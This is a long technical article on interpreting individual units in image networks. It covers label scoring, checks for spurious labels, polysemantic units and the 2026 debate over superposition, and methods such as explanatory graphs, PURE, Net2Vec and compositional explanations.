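A low score can mean that the label is wrong or that the generator drew it badly. Labels such as "white areas" are hard to draw, so a correct label for an early-layer unit may score low. The wording of the prompt also matters. In *CoSy*'s trials, prompts for close-up "photos" produced images with an average CLIP similarity of 0.72 to real photographs of the same class, compared with 0.64 for "paintings".

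The generated pictures also lack variety. Those from the close-up prompt averaged 0.89 in similarity to one another, so they resembled each other much more than they resembled real photographs. Changing the generator's random starting point barely changed the AUC for six output units, which shows that the test is repeatable but not that the pictures cover all kinds of lamp.

An image generator must also fill in details that the prompt leaves open. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025), which uses generated pictures to test whether one sentence follows from another, gives the example of a sentence that mentions water without specifying a sea, a lake or a river. The pictures generated from a sentence tended either all to include an extra object or all to omit it, so combining five of them did not average out such additions as the researchers had hoped. Similarly, if fifty generated pictures of lamps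 all show the lamp on a bedside table, they cannot be used to tell whether a unit detects lamps or tables.

Better generators reduce some of these errors. But *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) found that garbled text and distorted geometry were still the most common errors that every model introduced, and that the leading models also drew the wrong number of objects. These errors matter more for a label like "street sign" or "row of windows" than for "lamp".

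The problem is worse for unusual kinds of images. Ji and colleagues tested a network trained on satellite photographs, for which the generator's pictures had the wrong perspective and texture. The average activation rate was 75%, compared with 84% for a network trained on ordinary scenes, and CLIP-Dissect's rate fell from 57% to 43%. It is therefore worth checking the generated pictures before concluding that a label is wrong.

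### A short checking procedure

For a single unit, say a candidate lamp detector, four checks cover most of these problems:

1. **Use held-out images.** Choose the unit, label and threshold on one set of images, and compute the scores on another. Report recall and the false-alarm rate along with IoU, F1 or correlation, and say how many of the images contain a lamp. Resample the first set to see whether "lamp" keeps winning.
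2. **Try near-miss concepts.** Score the same unit for something narrower, something broader, something similar and something that often appears nearby, such as "desk lamp", "light source", "candle" and "bedside table". Add photographs or generated pictures of lamps without tables and tables without lamps. If "light source" scores higher than "lamp", change the label.
3. **Compare with random units.** Score a hundred randomly chosen units from the same layer for "lamp" on the held-out images. If many of them do nearly as well as the chosen unit, its score says more about the images than about the unit.
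4. **Repeat the test on a second dataset.** Keep the threshold fixed and use images from a different source. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), which Oikarinen and colleagues discuss, Bolukbasi and colleagues found units in a language model that seemed to have a clear meaning on one dataset and a completely different one on another.

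## Units that respond to several different things

A unit can also fail these checks because it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made unit 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet) the standard example. This unit responds strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

When two things activate a unit equally, its top images show a mixture of both, and anyone who looks at them will notice. A unit is more likely to mislead when it responds more strongly to one thing than to the other. For example, a unit might respond to both lamps and mushrooms in a collection that contains 100 photographs of lamps and 200 of mushrooms.

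| Threshold | Lamps above it | Mushrooms above it | Precision for "lamp" | Recall for "lamp" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30 | 0 | 100% | 30% |
| 5 | 70 | 120 | 37% | 70% |
| 3 | 90 | 180 | 33% | 90% |

All of the unit's top 30 images show lamps, so it looks like a pure lamp unit. But a threshold low enough to include most of the lamp images includes even more images of mushrooms. Network Dissection would probably miss the problem too, because its threshold is tight. La Rosa and colleagues found a real unit of this kind, which they matched with windmills, closets and amusement parks at different activation levels.

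### More concepts than units

The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, the idea that a network has more concepts to represent than it has units, so unrelated concepts have to share units.

Suppose a layer has four units, A, B, C and D, and represents each concept by activating two of them. There are six possible pairs, so the layer can represent six concepts. If A and B stand for "lamp", a unit in the next layer can detect lamps by responding only when both are active. But A also belongs to two other pairs, so if the six concepts are equally common, A alone detects lamps with a precision of only one third.

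The scheme becomes ambiguous when two concepts appear together. If units A and B represent "lamp" and units C and D represent "boat", a lamp on a boat activates all four units. Another pair of concepts, one represented by A and C and the other by B and D, would activate the same four. Sharing units therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur in the same place, such as cat faces and car fronts.

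Real networks would use weighted combinations of units instead of pairs. A layer with *n* units can have at most *n* exactly perpendicular concept directions, but many more that are almost perpendicular. Using these lets the layer represent more concepts, but the small overlaps between them cause interference.

If the superposition account is right, which concepts share a unit is largely arbitrary, and selecting single units is a poor way to find detectors. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, second models trained to separate the mixed concepts. Superposition is still a common starting point. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, treat it as one of the main obstacles to reading a network's weights directly.

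### The case against superposition in InceptionV1

In October 2026, Cammarata, one of the researchers behind the famous example, offered a "working hypothesis" in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. Cammarata now works at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools.

The hypothesis starts with a new reading of the cat and car unit. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026) reports that Cammarata now thinks the unit detects V shapes. A fox's pointed face, a flame and the spray from a fireboat all activate it, and round shapes lower its value. On this view, the older synthetic images were misleading because ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs that the search for images that strongly activate the unit drifted towards whiskers and fur. Cammarata's team constrained the search to follow the activations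 that real images produce, and also looked at what lowers the unit's value most.

*Zoom In* also described a circuit, or group of connected units, in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog units. This was the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata's team traced the circuit again by removing parts of it, and concluded that the "dog" units detect symmetrical-looking objects that face the camera, which can include cars. Cammarata adds that no later unit uses the combination of units that supposedly represents cars, and that nobody seems to have published a second circuit of this kind.

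Researchers originally found almost no interpretable units in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata blames architectural problems that made the late layers "overflow", along with weak tools that made them look worse. After architectural changes of the kind that help deep layers learn, 99% to 100% of the units in that layer were easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The large ones had, for example, separate units for many kinds of car, where the small ones had one unit for all cars.

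In a harsher test, Cammarata's team cut layer 3b from 480 units to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. InceptionV1 has no connections that let information bypass this layer, so everything had to pass through the ten units. According to 高, all ten were still clear. One merged ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two covered many kinds of circle. This is evidence against the idea that a network short of units mixes unrelated things. But curves and circles appear in nearly every photograph, so packing them together would cause a lot of interference. Superposition would be more plausible for rarer concepts in a late layer, so this test is weaker than the 48-fold reduction suggests.

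### What "easy to interpret" means

The figure of 99% to 100% reflects a judgement that a unit has a coherent description, based on improved synthetic images and on what raises and lowers its activation. It does not measure precision or recall. The judgement also depends on what counts as one thing, as Cammarata acknowledges for similar figures on language models. Those figures change with how far down the range of activations one looks and how broadly one defines a concept.

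Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a unit acquires new responses during training that grow out of its existing ones. In a language model, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". 高 gives an image example in which a unit begins with yellow rapeseed flowers, extends to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and finally responds to broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would think the combination arbitrary, although each step was reasonable.

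This explanation can fit almost anything, because a patient observer can find a chain of associations between most pairs of objects. To test it, researchers could merge pairs of unrelated units and ask judges to explain these alongside real units, without telling them which are which. If judges found a sensible theme for the merged units almost as often as for the real ones, the 99% figure would mean little.

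Other results could count against the hypothesis more directly:

- During training, a unit acquires a second response that has no connection with anything it responded to before.
- Networks trained from different random weights repeatedly pair concepts that have nothing to do with each other, with different pairs each time.
- A layer spreads one concept over unrelated units, and a later unit reads the combination back.

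Zimmermann and colleagues found in 2023 that people could predict the units of eight other networks no more easily than those of GoogLeNet. This suggests that newer architectures have not generally made units much easier to predict, though the researchers sampled units from the whole network and used the older synthetic method. 高 reports that over 99% of last-layer units are also readable in modern architectures such as ConvNeXt. But when Yan and colleagues relabelled ConvNeXt units on resampled images, the most frequent Network Dissection label appeared in only 28% of the runs. Unstable labels may come from a list of concepts that doesn't fit the units, so this result does not refute Cammarata either.

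If unit 4e:55 detects V shapes, it responds to one coherent feature, but anyone using it to find cats will still get the same false alarms from cars. This explanation helps users predict those false alarms, and the unit might be useful as a V detector.

### What the language-model studies add

Most of the debate since October 2026 has been about language models, specifically the neurons in their MLP blocks, which resemble the fully connected layers of AlexNet. These neurons can have strong negative activations as well as positive ones, and each sign is called a "pole". From preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs.

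*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, reports tests on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. The researchers then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest, though the researchers accept that some are "genuinely polysemantic".

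They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron, then had another model use it to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The predictions were 95% accurate at telling passages where the neuron fired from random text. Random text is easy to reject, as random labels were in *CoSy*'s test. Even if the false positive and false negative rates both stayed at 5%, a neuron that fires in 1% of passages would fire in only about 16% of the passages where the model predicts it will.

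Before this sparsity result, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) had found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features of sparse autoencoders. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) later criticized the sparsity result, using measurements of 23 open models that allowed each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needs for each word or word fragment falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons. Someone tracing one prediction therefore has more neurons to examine in a large model, even if each neuron is clear.

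The model that Goodfire tested sends each word fragment to a few specialised groups of neurons and to one group that is always on. Tigges and colleagues left the always-on group untouched and did not count it. When inneratom-ai counted it, the share of neurons kept rose from about 8% to 18%. These figures measure only how many neurons matter at once, not whether a neuron has one meaning.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what a neuron contributes to a language model's output instead of what makes it fire. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and it raises the probability of the word "John"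 both times.

The neuron has a consistent effect on the output, but it would be a bad detector of either password crackers or Gospels, because a detector depends on what makes a unit fire. Shone and Dunlap do not dispute that neurons respond to unrelated inputs. Their 1% is also a share of cases rather than neurons, so a neuron could contribute different concepts on different occasions without adding to that figure.

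In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) thinks superposition in language models occurs in the residual stream, the running total that each block reads from and adds to. In MLP neurons, superposition would cause too much interference, and compression is less necessary. ResNets have a similar running total, which includes the units that researchers usually test at the end of a ResNet's blocks. If the argument applies to image networks, those units may be more mixed than the ones inside the blocks, but nobody in this debate has tested that.

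The percentages from language models therefore do not carry over to image networks. One reason is that weak activations may matter more in image networks. Goodfire found that the strongest activations account for most of the effect in a language model, whereas La Rosa and colleagues changed about as many of an image network's predictions by masking a weaker range of activations as by masking the top 0.5%. The two tests differ in what they remove, so the contrast is only suggestive. The method does carry over, which is to trace a unit's inputs and effects before deciding that its responses are unrelated.

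In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether Goodfire's results would hold for gibberish, malicious prompts and other unusual texts. The same concern about test data applies to image units. Unit 4e:55 would appear to respond only to cats if the test images included no cars, flames or foxes.

### Splitting a unit by position

A mixed unit may still be useful if one can separate its responses. *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) does this for units that respond to several parts of the same animal, such as a horse's head and neck. The method needs no part labels. It assumes that a real part keeps a fairly stable position relative to other parts, while responses to background and texture can appear anywhere.

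An explanatory graph has one level for each chosen layer of the network. Each point in the graph is a "pattern", which stands for one of the parts that a unit responds to. In VGG-16, the researchers used four layers and allowed each unit 20 patterns in the two higher layers and 40 in the two lower ones. They fitted the graph from the top layer down:

1. Give each pattern a random expected position in the image.
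2. Divide the unit's activation at each place among its patterns, according to how close the place is to where each pattern should be. An extra "none" category takes the activation that fits no pattern.
3. Move each pattern's expected position towards the activation assigned to it.
4. Link the pattern to the 15 patterns in the layer above that best predict its position. (The top layer has nothing above it, so its patterns simply have a usual place in the image.)
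5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 20 rounds, then start on the next layer down.

The links let a pattern move with the animal. Let *μ*_V be the expected position of pattern *V*, *μ*_U that of a linked pattern *U* in the layer above, and *p*_U the place where the program found *U* in the current image. *V* should then be near

*p*_U + *μ*_V − *μ*_U,

which is the position of *U* plus the usual offset between the two. Each link gives a Gaussian around such a point, and the program combines them by taking their geometric mean. To locate *V* in an image, it picks the place where the unit's activation multiplied by this combined value is highest.

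Suppose a unit responds to ears and muzzles, and its ear pattern has a single link, which predicts an ear at (100, 80) with a spread of 20 pixels. The unit has an activation of 5 at (104, 78) and of 8 at (100, 140). Without its constant factor, the Gaussian is 0.98 at the first position and 0.01 at the second, so the scores are 4.9 and 0.09. The ear pattern is therefore assigned the weaker activation, and the stronger one remains available for the muzzle pattern, whereas a method based only on the highest activation would have reported the muzzle.

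Zhang and colleagues tested whether a pattern stays on one part by measuring its distance from the marked head, back and tail of birds in CUB-200-2011. They expressed each distance as a share of the image's diagonal, computed its standard deviation across images, and averaged the three standard deviations. A lower average means a steadier position.

| Network | Strongest point of a whole unit | Pattern in the graph |
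|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.133 | 0.085 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.135 | 0.086 |
| VGG-16 | 0.140 | 0.064 |
| VAE-GAN encoder | 0.194 | 0.107 |

Patterns are clearly steadier in position than whole units, but the method makes this result more likely. It gives preference to activations near an expected position, and the researchers had cropped the images to the animal. A pattern can therefore stay in one place even if what it responds to there varies. The researchers also asked people to judge whether each pattern's images showed the same part, and patterns again did better than whole units.

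The graphs also helped to locate named parts from very few marked examples. On the CUB birds, the normalised error was 0.086, compared with 0.233 for the single-unit method of Simon and colleagues. Further training on bird images raised the single-unit error to 0.327, so it does not explain the difference. Over six kinds of animal from PASCAL-Part, the average error was 0.177 with the graphs and 0.260 with the single-unit method, although the single-unit method was better for cows, at 0.220 against 0.258. As with the part graphs, the accuracy comes from combining many patterns.

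The method separates responses by position, so it would not help much with the cat and car unit, because a cat's face and a car's front can both be in the middle of a photograph. Zhang and colleagues also fitted each graph to a single kind of object, so no graph had to separate responses to cats from responses to cars.

### Splitting by appearance, circuit or strength

The simplest way to separate the different-looking things a unit responds to is to group similar crops of its top images, as Ji and colleagues do. For unit 4e:55, this would probably produce a group of cat faces and a group of car fronts, each with its own name.

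Grouping finds only the things that appear in the unit's top images. In the lamp and mushroom example, the top 30 images would form one or more groups of lamps, and the mushrooms would never appear. Sampling images from several activation levels avoids this. Grouping is also less clearly useful for detection. To use the "cat" half of the unit on a new photograph, one must compare the active region with the cat group, and the model that makes the comparison then does much of the detecting.

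PURE, which Dreyer and colleagues published in 2024, groups the same images by how much each unit in the layer below contributed to the activation. Each group of images with similar contributions becomes a "virtual" unit with its own circuit. If fur and ear units drive 4e:55 on cats, and headlight and metal units drive it on cars, PURE will separate the cats from the cars even if the crops have similar CLIP embeddings. On ResNets trained on ImageNet, PURE separated features better than grouping images by the network's activations did, when the researchers used CLIP to measure how similar the images in each group were.

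PURE could also help test Cammarata's reading. The V-shape explanation becomes more plausible if the same edge units activate 4e:55 on cats, cars and flames. If the contributing units are entirely different, 4e:55 looks more like a combination of separate detectors. Like simple grouping, PURE starts from the top images, so it misses whatever activates the unit less strongly.

A third approach divides a unit's activations by strength. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026) reports that in language models, a unit's activations for different concepts form roughly bell-shaped distributions with little overlap. A value between 4 and 6 could then indicate one concept and a value above 8 another. But in an image network, a lamp that is small, distant or half hidden usually produces a weaker activation than a large one in full view, so its activation may fall into the mushroom range. La Rosa and colleagues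 found separate labels for five ranges, which shows that the typical concept changes with strength, but not that the ranges are pure enough for detection.

### Units that respond when something is missing

All these remedies look for things whose presence activates the unit. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, studied units whose activation rises when a concept is absent. They say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's activation:

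*a*(image with the concept) < *a*(image without it).

A network can build such a unit from one positive and one negative connection. For example, adding the output of a "red coat" unit and subtracting the output of a "spaniel snout" unit would help a unit distinguish Irish setters, which have red coats, from spaniels.

| Image | Red coat | Spaniel snout | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish setter | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
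| Reddish spaniel | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| White spaniel | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Empty road | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unit's top images all show red coats and no spaniel snouts. But they also show no buses, lamps or snow, so nobody could tell from them that a snout lowers the unit's output. The unit's lowest outputs don't help either, because the network replaces negative sums with zero, which gives the white spaniel the same output as the empty road.

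Hesse and colleagues therefore search for the images that give the lowest values before this replacement. This search would find the white spaniel. Cammarata used the same kind of search to discover that round shapes suppress unit 4e:55. A second technique calculates which regions in images of other classes lower the score of the class in question. On a spaniel photograph, it would mark the snout as evidence against "Irish setter". The usual version is applied only to images of setters, so it can't mark a spaniel's snout.

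Hesse and colleagues report that networks trained on ImageNet use the absence of concepts, especially to distinguish similar classes, and that taking these absences into account makes it easier to remove a network's biases. Some earlier methods could produce labels such as "water and not blue", but Hesse and colleagues point out that these labels only show that the active region and the blue region do not overlap, not that adding blue would lower the activation.

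The definition sets no minimum size for the drop, so even a very slight suppression meets it. It also refers to a particular image, and a concept may suppress a unit in one setting but not in another. A user should therefore measure the size of the effect on the images where it matters. For a lamp unit, this means adding other objects to photographs of lamps, without covering the lamp, and checking whether the activation falls below the threshold. If adding a television pushes it below the threshold, the unit will miss lamps in many living rooms, and its top images would not have shown this.

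## One unit or a combination of units

The best single unit for detecting lamps will miss some lamps that other units in the same layer respond to. A weighted combination of units could catch more of them, but someone has to label enough images to set the weights. A more basic question is whether single units are special. Conv5 in AlexNet gives 256 numbers at each position, and any weighted sum of those numbers could serve as a detector, just as a single number can.

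### Mixing the units at random

Zhou and colleagues set out two hypotheses. The first is that concepts line up with most directions in a layer, so a random mixture of units should match them as often as a single unit does. Earlier research had found no difference between single units and random combinations, as this hypothesis predicts. The second is that training aligns concepts with the units themselves, so mixing the units should destroy most of the matches.

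To decide between them, the researchers multiplied the 256 conv5 activations at each position by a random orthogonal matrix *Q*, which rotates the list of values without changing lengths or angles. Here is the same operation with only two units, a lamp unit *a* and a dog unit *b*, rotated by 45 degrees:

| Image | *a* | *b* | (*a* + *b*) / √2 | (*b* − *a*) / √2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 4 | 0 | 2.8 | −2.8 |
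| Dog | 0 | 4 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The first mixture has the same value for lamps and dogs, so it detects neither. The two mixtures together still contain all the information, because subtracting the second from the first and dividing by √2 recovers *a*. With 256 units, a typical weight in each mixture is about 1/16, so the lamp unit contributes little to any of them.

This rotation caused the 80% drop in unique detectors mentioned earlier. Partial rotations caused smaller drops. Ten more full rotations of networks trained on Places365 and ImageNet also reduced the number of matches, with a larger drop in the Places365 network, which had more matches to begin with.

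The researchers then retrained the layers above a rotated and an unrotated copy of the pooled conv5 units. Accuracy on Places365 rose from 50.3% to 51.7% with the rotated copy and to 51.9% with the unrotated one. The later layers can therefore classify scenes almost equally well whether or not single units match concepts. The researchers suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for a network to rotate its units during training, which would explain why networks trained with it have fewer detectors.

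The rotation test shows that units match concepts far better than random mixtures do, but not that a unit is the best possible detector for its concept, because the test doesn't include a search for good combinations. Suppose the ideal lamp detector is an equal mixture of three units. Each of the three has a cosine similarity of 0.58 to that mixture, while a random direction typically has one of about 0.06. The units would easily outscore random directions in the test, even though the mixture would detect lamps better than any one of them.

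### Learning a weight for every unit

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi looked for combinations of units that detect concepts well. They started from the premise, shared with the idea of superposition, that a network has fewer units than concepts to represent, and reasoned that at least some concepts must involve several units. For each concept in Broden, they learned one weight per unit and compared the weighted combination with the best single unit.

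To mark a concept's pixels, they combined the units' active regions:

*M*(*x*) = *σ*( Σₖ *w*ₖ · [*a*ₖ > *T*ₖ] ),

where the bracket is 1 if unit *k* is above its threshold and 0 otherwise, and *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*z*). A pixel counts as part of the concept if *M* is above one half, which happens when the weights of the active units add up to more than zero. Suppose a lampshade unit has a weight of 2, a unit for bright spots 1, and a window unit −1.5. A sunlit window activates the last two, for a total of −0.5, so the combination correctly rejects it. A single unit has no way to use evidence against the concept that other units provide.

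To decide whether a whole image contains the concept, Fong and Vedaldi averaged each activation map and learned a weight for each average, plus a constant. This is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations. The table shows the share of concepts for which the learned weights did at least as well as the best single unit in AlexNet when tested on images not used for training.

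| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking pixels | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Classifying images | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

Even for colours, combinations scored up to four times as high as single units. The improvement was five- to sixfold in networks trained without human labels and two- to fourfold in networks trained with them, which suggests that networks trained without labels spread concepts over more units.

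For dogs and trains, the best single unit often missed the object entirely in a photograph (an IoU of zero), commonly because no activation passed the threshold. The weighted combinations for dogs and airplanes still gave sensible outlines on most of their weaker examples.

Two features of the tests make the detectors look better than they would in use. The IoU covers only images that contain the concept, so a dog detector that also marks every cat is penalized only for cats that appear in images with dogs. The classification test contains equal numbers of images with and without the concept, so it gives little information about precision when the concept is rare.

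A good combination can use only some of a layer's units. Fong and Vedaldi kept the units with the largest weights, learned new weights for those units alone, and varied how many they kept. Performance at marking pixels peaked at about 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Classification needed about 15 units for scenes and no more than 50 for most other kinds of concept. Later researchers have used the 16-unit version as a baseline, for example in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023).

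Searching for a single unit is a reasonable start even for someone who wants a combination, because in conv5 a unit's own IoU correlated significantly with its learned weight in the combination for 82% of concepts. But the unit found this way may respond to many concepts. One conv5 unit responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, and about 15% of conv1 units were each the best choice for marking the pixels of at least 20 concepts.

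### When the combination does worse

Learned weights did worse than the best single unit mainly when there were few examples. Of the 133 concepts for which this happened in classification with conv5, 103 had at most 20 positive training images and all but one had fewer than 100. With only 20 pictures of a concept, training 256 weights can easily produce a combination that fits those pictures and little else. Choosing one unit out of 256 carries much less of this risk, but does not remove it, as the unstable results with 3 to 12 marked birds showed. For marking pixels, failures also occurred with objects that cover less than 1% of the image.

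Combinations can also learn the wrong thing. Fong and Vedaldi compared the weights for different concepts by cosine similarity, where 1 means that the units have the same relative weights for both concepts. Which concepts were most similar depended on the task.

| Concept | Closest when marking pixels | Closest when classifying images |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | cat (0.81), horse (0.73) | muzzle (0.73), paw (0.65) |
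| Wheel | bicycle (0.86), motorbike (0.66) | headlight (0.66), car (0.53) |
| House | building (0.77), henhouse (0.62) | path (0.56), dacha (0.54) |

A classifier trained only on which images contain a wheel can use headlights as evidence, since the two usually appear together. It may then be more accurate than any wheel unit on ordinary street scenes but less accurate on a photograph of a spare wheel in a garage. Marking the concept's pixels in the training images discourages this, but takes much more labour than labelling whole images.

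### Adding units one at a time

A simpler way to combine units is to add them one by one. Xie, Sarker and colleagues (2017), in *Relating Input Concepts to Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, started with the unit whose region best matched a marked object, then repeatedly added whichever unit raised the IoU most. They stopped when no unit raised it by more than 0.01.

Take a lamp that covers 100 pixels. These three units are invented.

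| Units | Lamp pixels covered | Other pixels covered | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60, all on the shade | 10 | 0.55 |
| B | 50, all among A's 60 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 30, all on the base | 10 | 0.27 |
| A and B | 60 | 10 | 0.55 |
| A and C | 90 | 20 | 0.75 |

The procedure picks A first. It then picks C, although B scores much higher than C on its own, because B covers nothing that A misses. Choosing the two units with the highest individual scores, A and B, would have been no better than using A alone.

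On 800 scene photographs with 370 kinds of object, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet had an average IoU of 0.315. In one bedroom photograph, the bed scored 0.802 and the stairs 0.225. These scores are much higher than Network Dissection's, but Xie and colleagues used the object's known outline to select units separately for each image. A detector could not select units this way in a new photograph, where the outline is unknown. The scores measure how well some set of units can cover the object, which is a rough upper limit for a detector.

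### Mining for units that fire together

Pattern mining looks for sets of units that recur across many images, and the only labels it needs are the images' class names. In *Mid-level Deep Pattern Mining* (2015), Li, Liu and colleagues cut photographs into patches and recorded which units of a fully connected layer had the highest activations on each patch, ignoring the exact values. They then used a technique that shops use to find products people buy together, searching for sets of units that occur often (high support) and mostly in one class (high confidence).

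Suppose units 12, 507 and 3021 are all among the most strongly active units on 400 of 20,000 patches, and 360 of those 400 patches come from bedrooms. The set of three units then has a support of 2% and a confidence of 90% for "bedroom", even if each unit alone is active in many kinds of room. The 400 patches can then serve as examples for training a detector.

*PatternNet* (Li, Ellis and colleagues, 2017) combines maps from the last convolutional layer instead, which avoids the slow step of cutting out patches. Both methods return visual patterns that are typical of a class, so a person still has to look at each pattern to identify it as, for example, a pillow or a headboard. This makes them more suitable for finding out what distinguishes bedrooms from other scenes than for getting a detector of an object chosen in advance, such as a lamp.

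### Describing one unit with a logical formula

All these methods combine units to fit one concept. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, instead combined concepts to fit one unit. They extended Network Dissection from single labels to logical formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", which describes one of the units they studied.

The next table uses invented numbers for such a unit, which is active on 100 pixels in total.

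| Formula | Pixels it covers | Active pixels among them | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 300 | 40 | 40 / 360 = 0.11 |
| river | 150 | 30 | 30 / 220 = 0.14 |
| water OR river | 450 | 70 | 70 / 480 = 0.15 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 250 | 65 | 65 / 285 = 0.23 |

Adding NOT blue loses five active pixels but removes 195 inactive ones, so the IoU rises.

With 1,105 concepts and three ways to join them (AND, OR and AND NOT), there are about 12 billion formulas of three concepts, counting different orders separately. Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search, which follows only the most promising candidates:

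1. Score every concept alone and keep the ten best.
2. Join each of the ten to every other concept in every permitted way, and score the results.
3. Keep the ten best formulas and repeat until they reach the maximum length.

Describing each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes with one concept gave a mean IoU of 0.059. Formulas of up to ten concepts raised it to 0.099, and longer formulas added little more.

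A formula combining several concepts describes unit 106 better than any single label. The best single label is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, just enough for the unit to count as a bullring detector under Network Dissection. A formula of three concepts reaches 0.12, and one of ten reaches 0.17. The ten-concept formula includes eight kinds of sports ground, such as tennis courts and baseball fields, and excludes football fields and railings. The unit evidently responds to sports grounds in general. A user can tell from the formula which false alarms to expect, although the formula doesn't make the unit better at finding bullrings.

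Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units with their ten-concept formulas and judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. Of the other 88 units, 50 had formulas whose concepts clearly belonged together, and 10 detected a narrower version of a listed concept. The remaining 28 responded to something visually coherent that their formulas did not convey. One of these matched "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", apparently because it detects vertical rails, which Broden has no label for. If so, the formula wrongly predicts that the unit will respond to a cradle without bars and will not respond to a garden fence. The formula is still useful as a hint that a concept is missing from the list.

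### When a longer formula is overfitting

A formula's IoU almost always rises with its length, so the rise alone is no evidence of a better description. A decomposition in La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, helps to show how easily this happens. Let *N* be the size of the unit's active region, *I* the part of it that the formula covers, and *E* the area that the formula covers outside it. Then

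IoU = *I* / (*N* + *E*).

Adding another concept with OR increases the intersection *I* by *i* and the union *E* by *e*. The IoU rises whenever *i*/*e* is greater than the current IoU. The unit therefore has to be active on only about 5% of the newly covered pixels when the IoU is 0.05, and on about 15% when it is 0.17. Both figures are well above 0.5%, the share of all positions where the unit is active, but while the IoU is still low, some concepts will pass by luck, as they can in a search for a single label.

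Measurements by La Rosa and colleagues on the last layer of a ResNet18 suggest that three-concept formulas describe a unit only slightly more fully than single labels do.

| | One concept | Up to three concepts |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Share of the active region that the label covers | 14% | 15% |
| Share of the labelled area where the unit is active | 15% | 18% |
| Similarity of the activations when only the labelled area is visible | 0.62 | 0.57 |

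The IoU rises by more than half, but the label still leaves about 85% of the active region unexplained. The last row shows whether the unit's activations stay the same when everything outside the labelled area is hidden. The formulas do slightly worse on this measure. A single label often covers much of the active region or stays mostly within it, but not both. Much of the gain in IoU probably comes from formulas balancing the two better.

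Mu and Andreas did not report IoU on held-out images, and *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language, notes that they did no "groundedness" validation of the method. An easy check is to find the formula on half of the images and score it on the other half after each added concept. "Tennis court" belongs in the description of unit 106 if it still raises the IoU on the second half. Running the same search on random mixtures of units, as in the rotation test, would show how much a ten-concept formula can gain from the search alone. A theme that people can name, such as sports grounds, is further evidence, but it is weak if they see the formula before they look for the theme.

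### Faster searches and more concepts

Beam search can miss the best formula because it drops pairs of concepts that score poorly, even if adding a third concept might give a high score. La Rosa and Gilpin built a search that is guaranteed to find the formula with the highest IoU, in about the time an exhaustive beam search takes. It discards a group of formulas once it can prove that none of them has the highest IoU. When concepts overlapped, as colours and objects do, between 10% and 40% of the formulas from beam search were not the best. The guarantee covers only the images used in the search. The method does not reduce overfitting, and a more thorough search may increase it.

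The clustered version, which finds a separate formula for each of five activation ranges, relies on a similar shortcut. It uses the sizes and outer limits of the marked regions to calculate the highest IoU each candidate formula could have, and skips the candidate if that is too low. This reduced the average number of formulas scored in full from 39,656 per unit to 129, and the time from over an hour to under two minutes.

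Mu and Andreas looked only at the strongest activations and found that 31% of units respond to unrelated things. La Rosa and colleagues looked at all five activation ranges and found a much larger share. Other units become more specific as their activation rises. One responds to streets throughout its range, but in increasingly specific settings at higher activations. Lowering the threshold for such a unit gives a broader detector of the same kind of thing.

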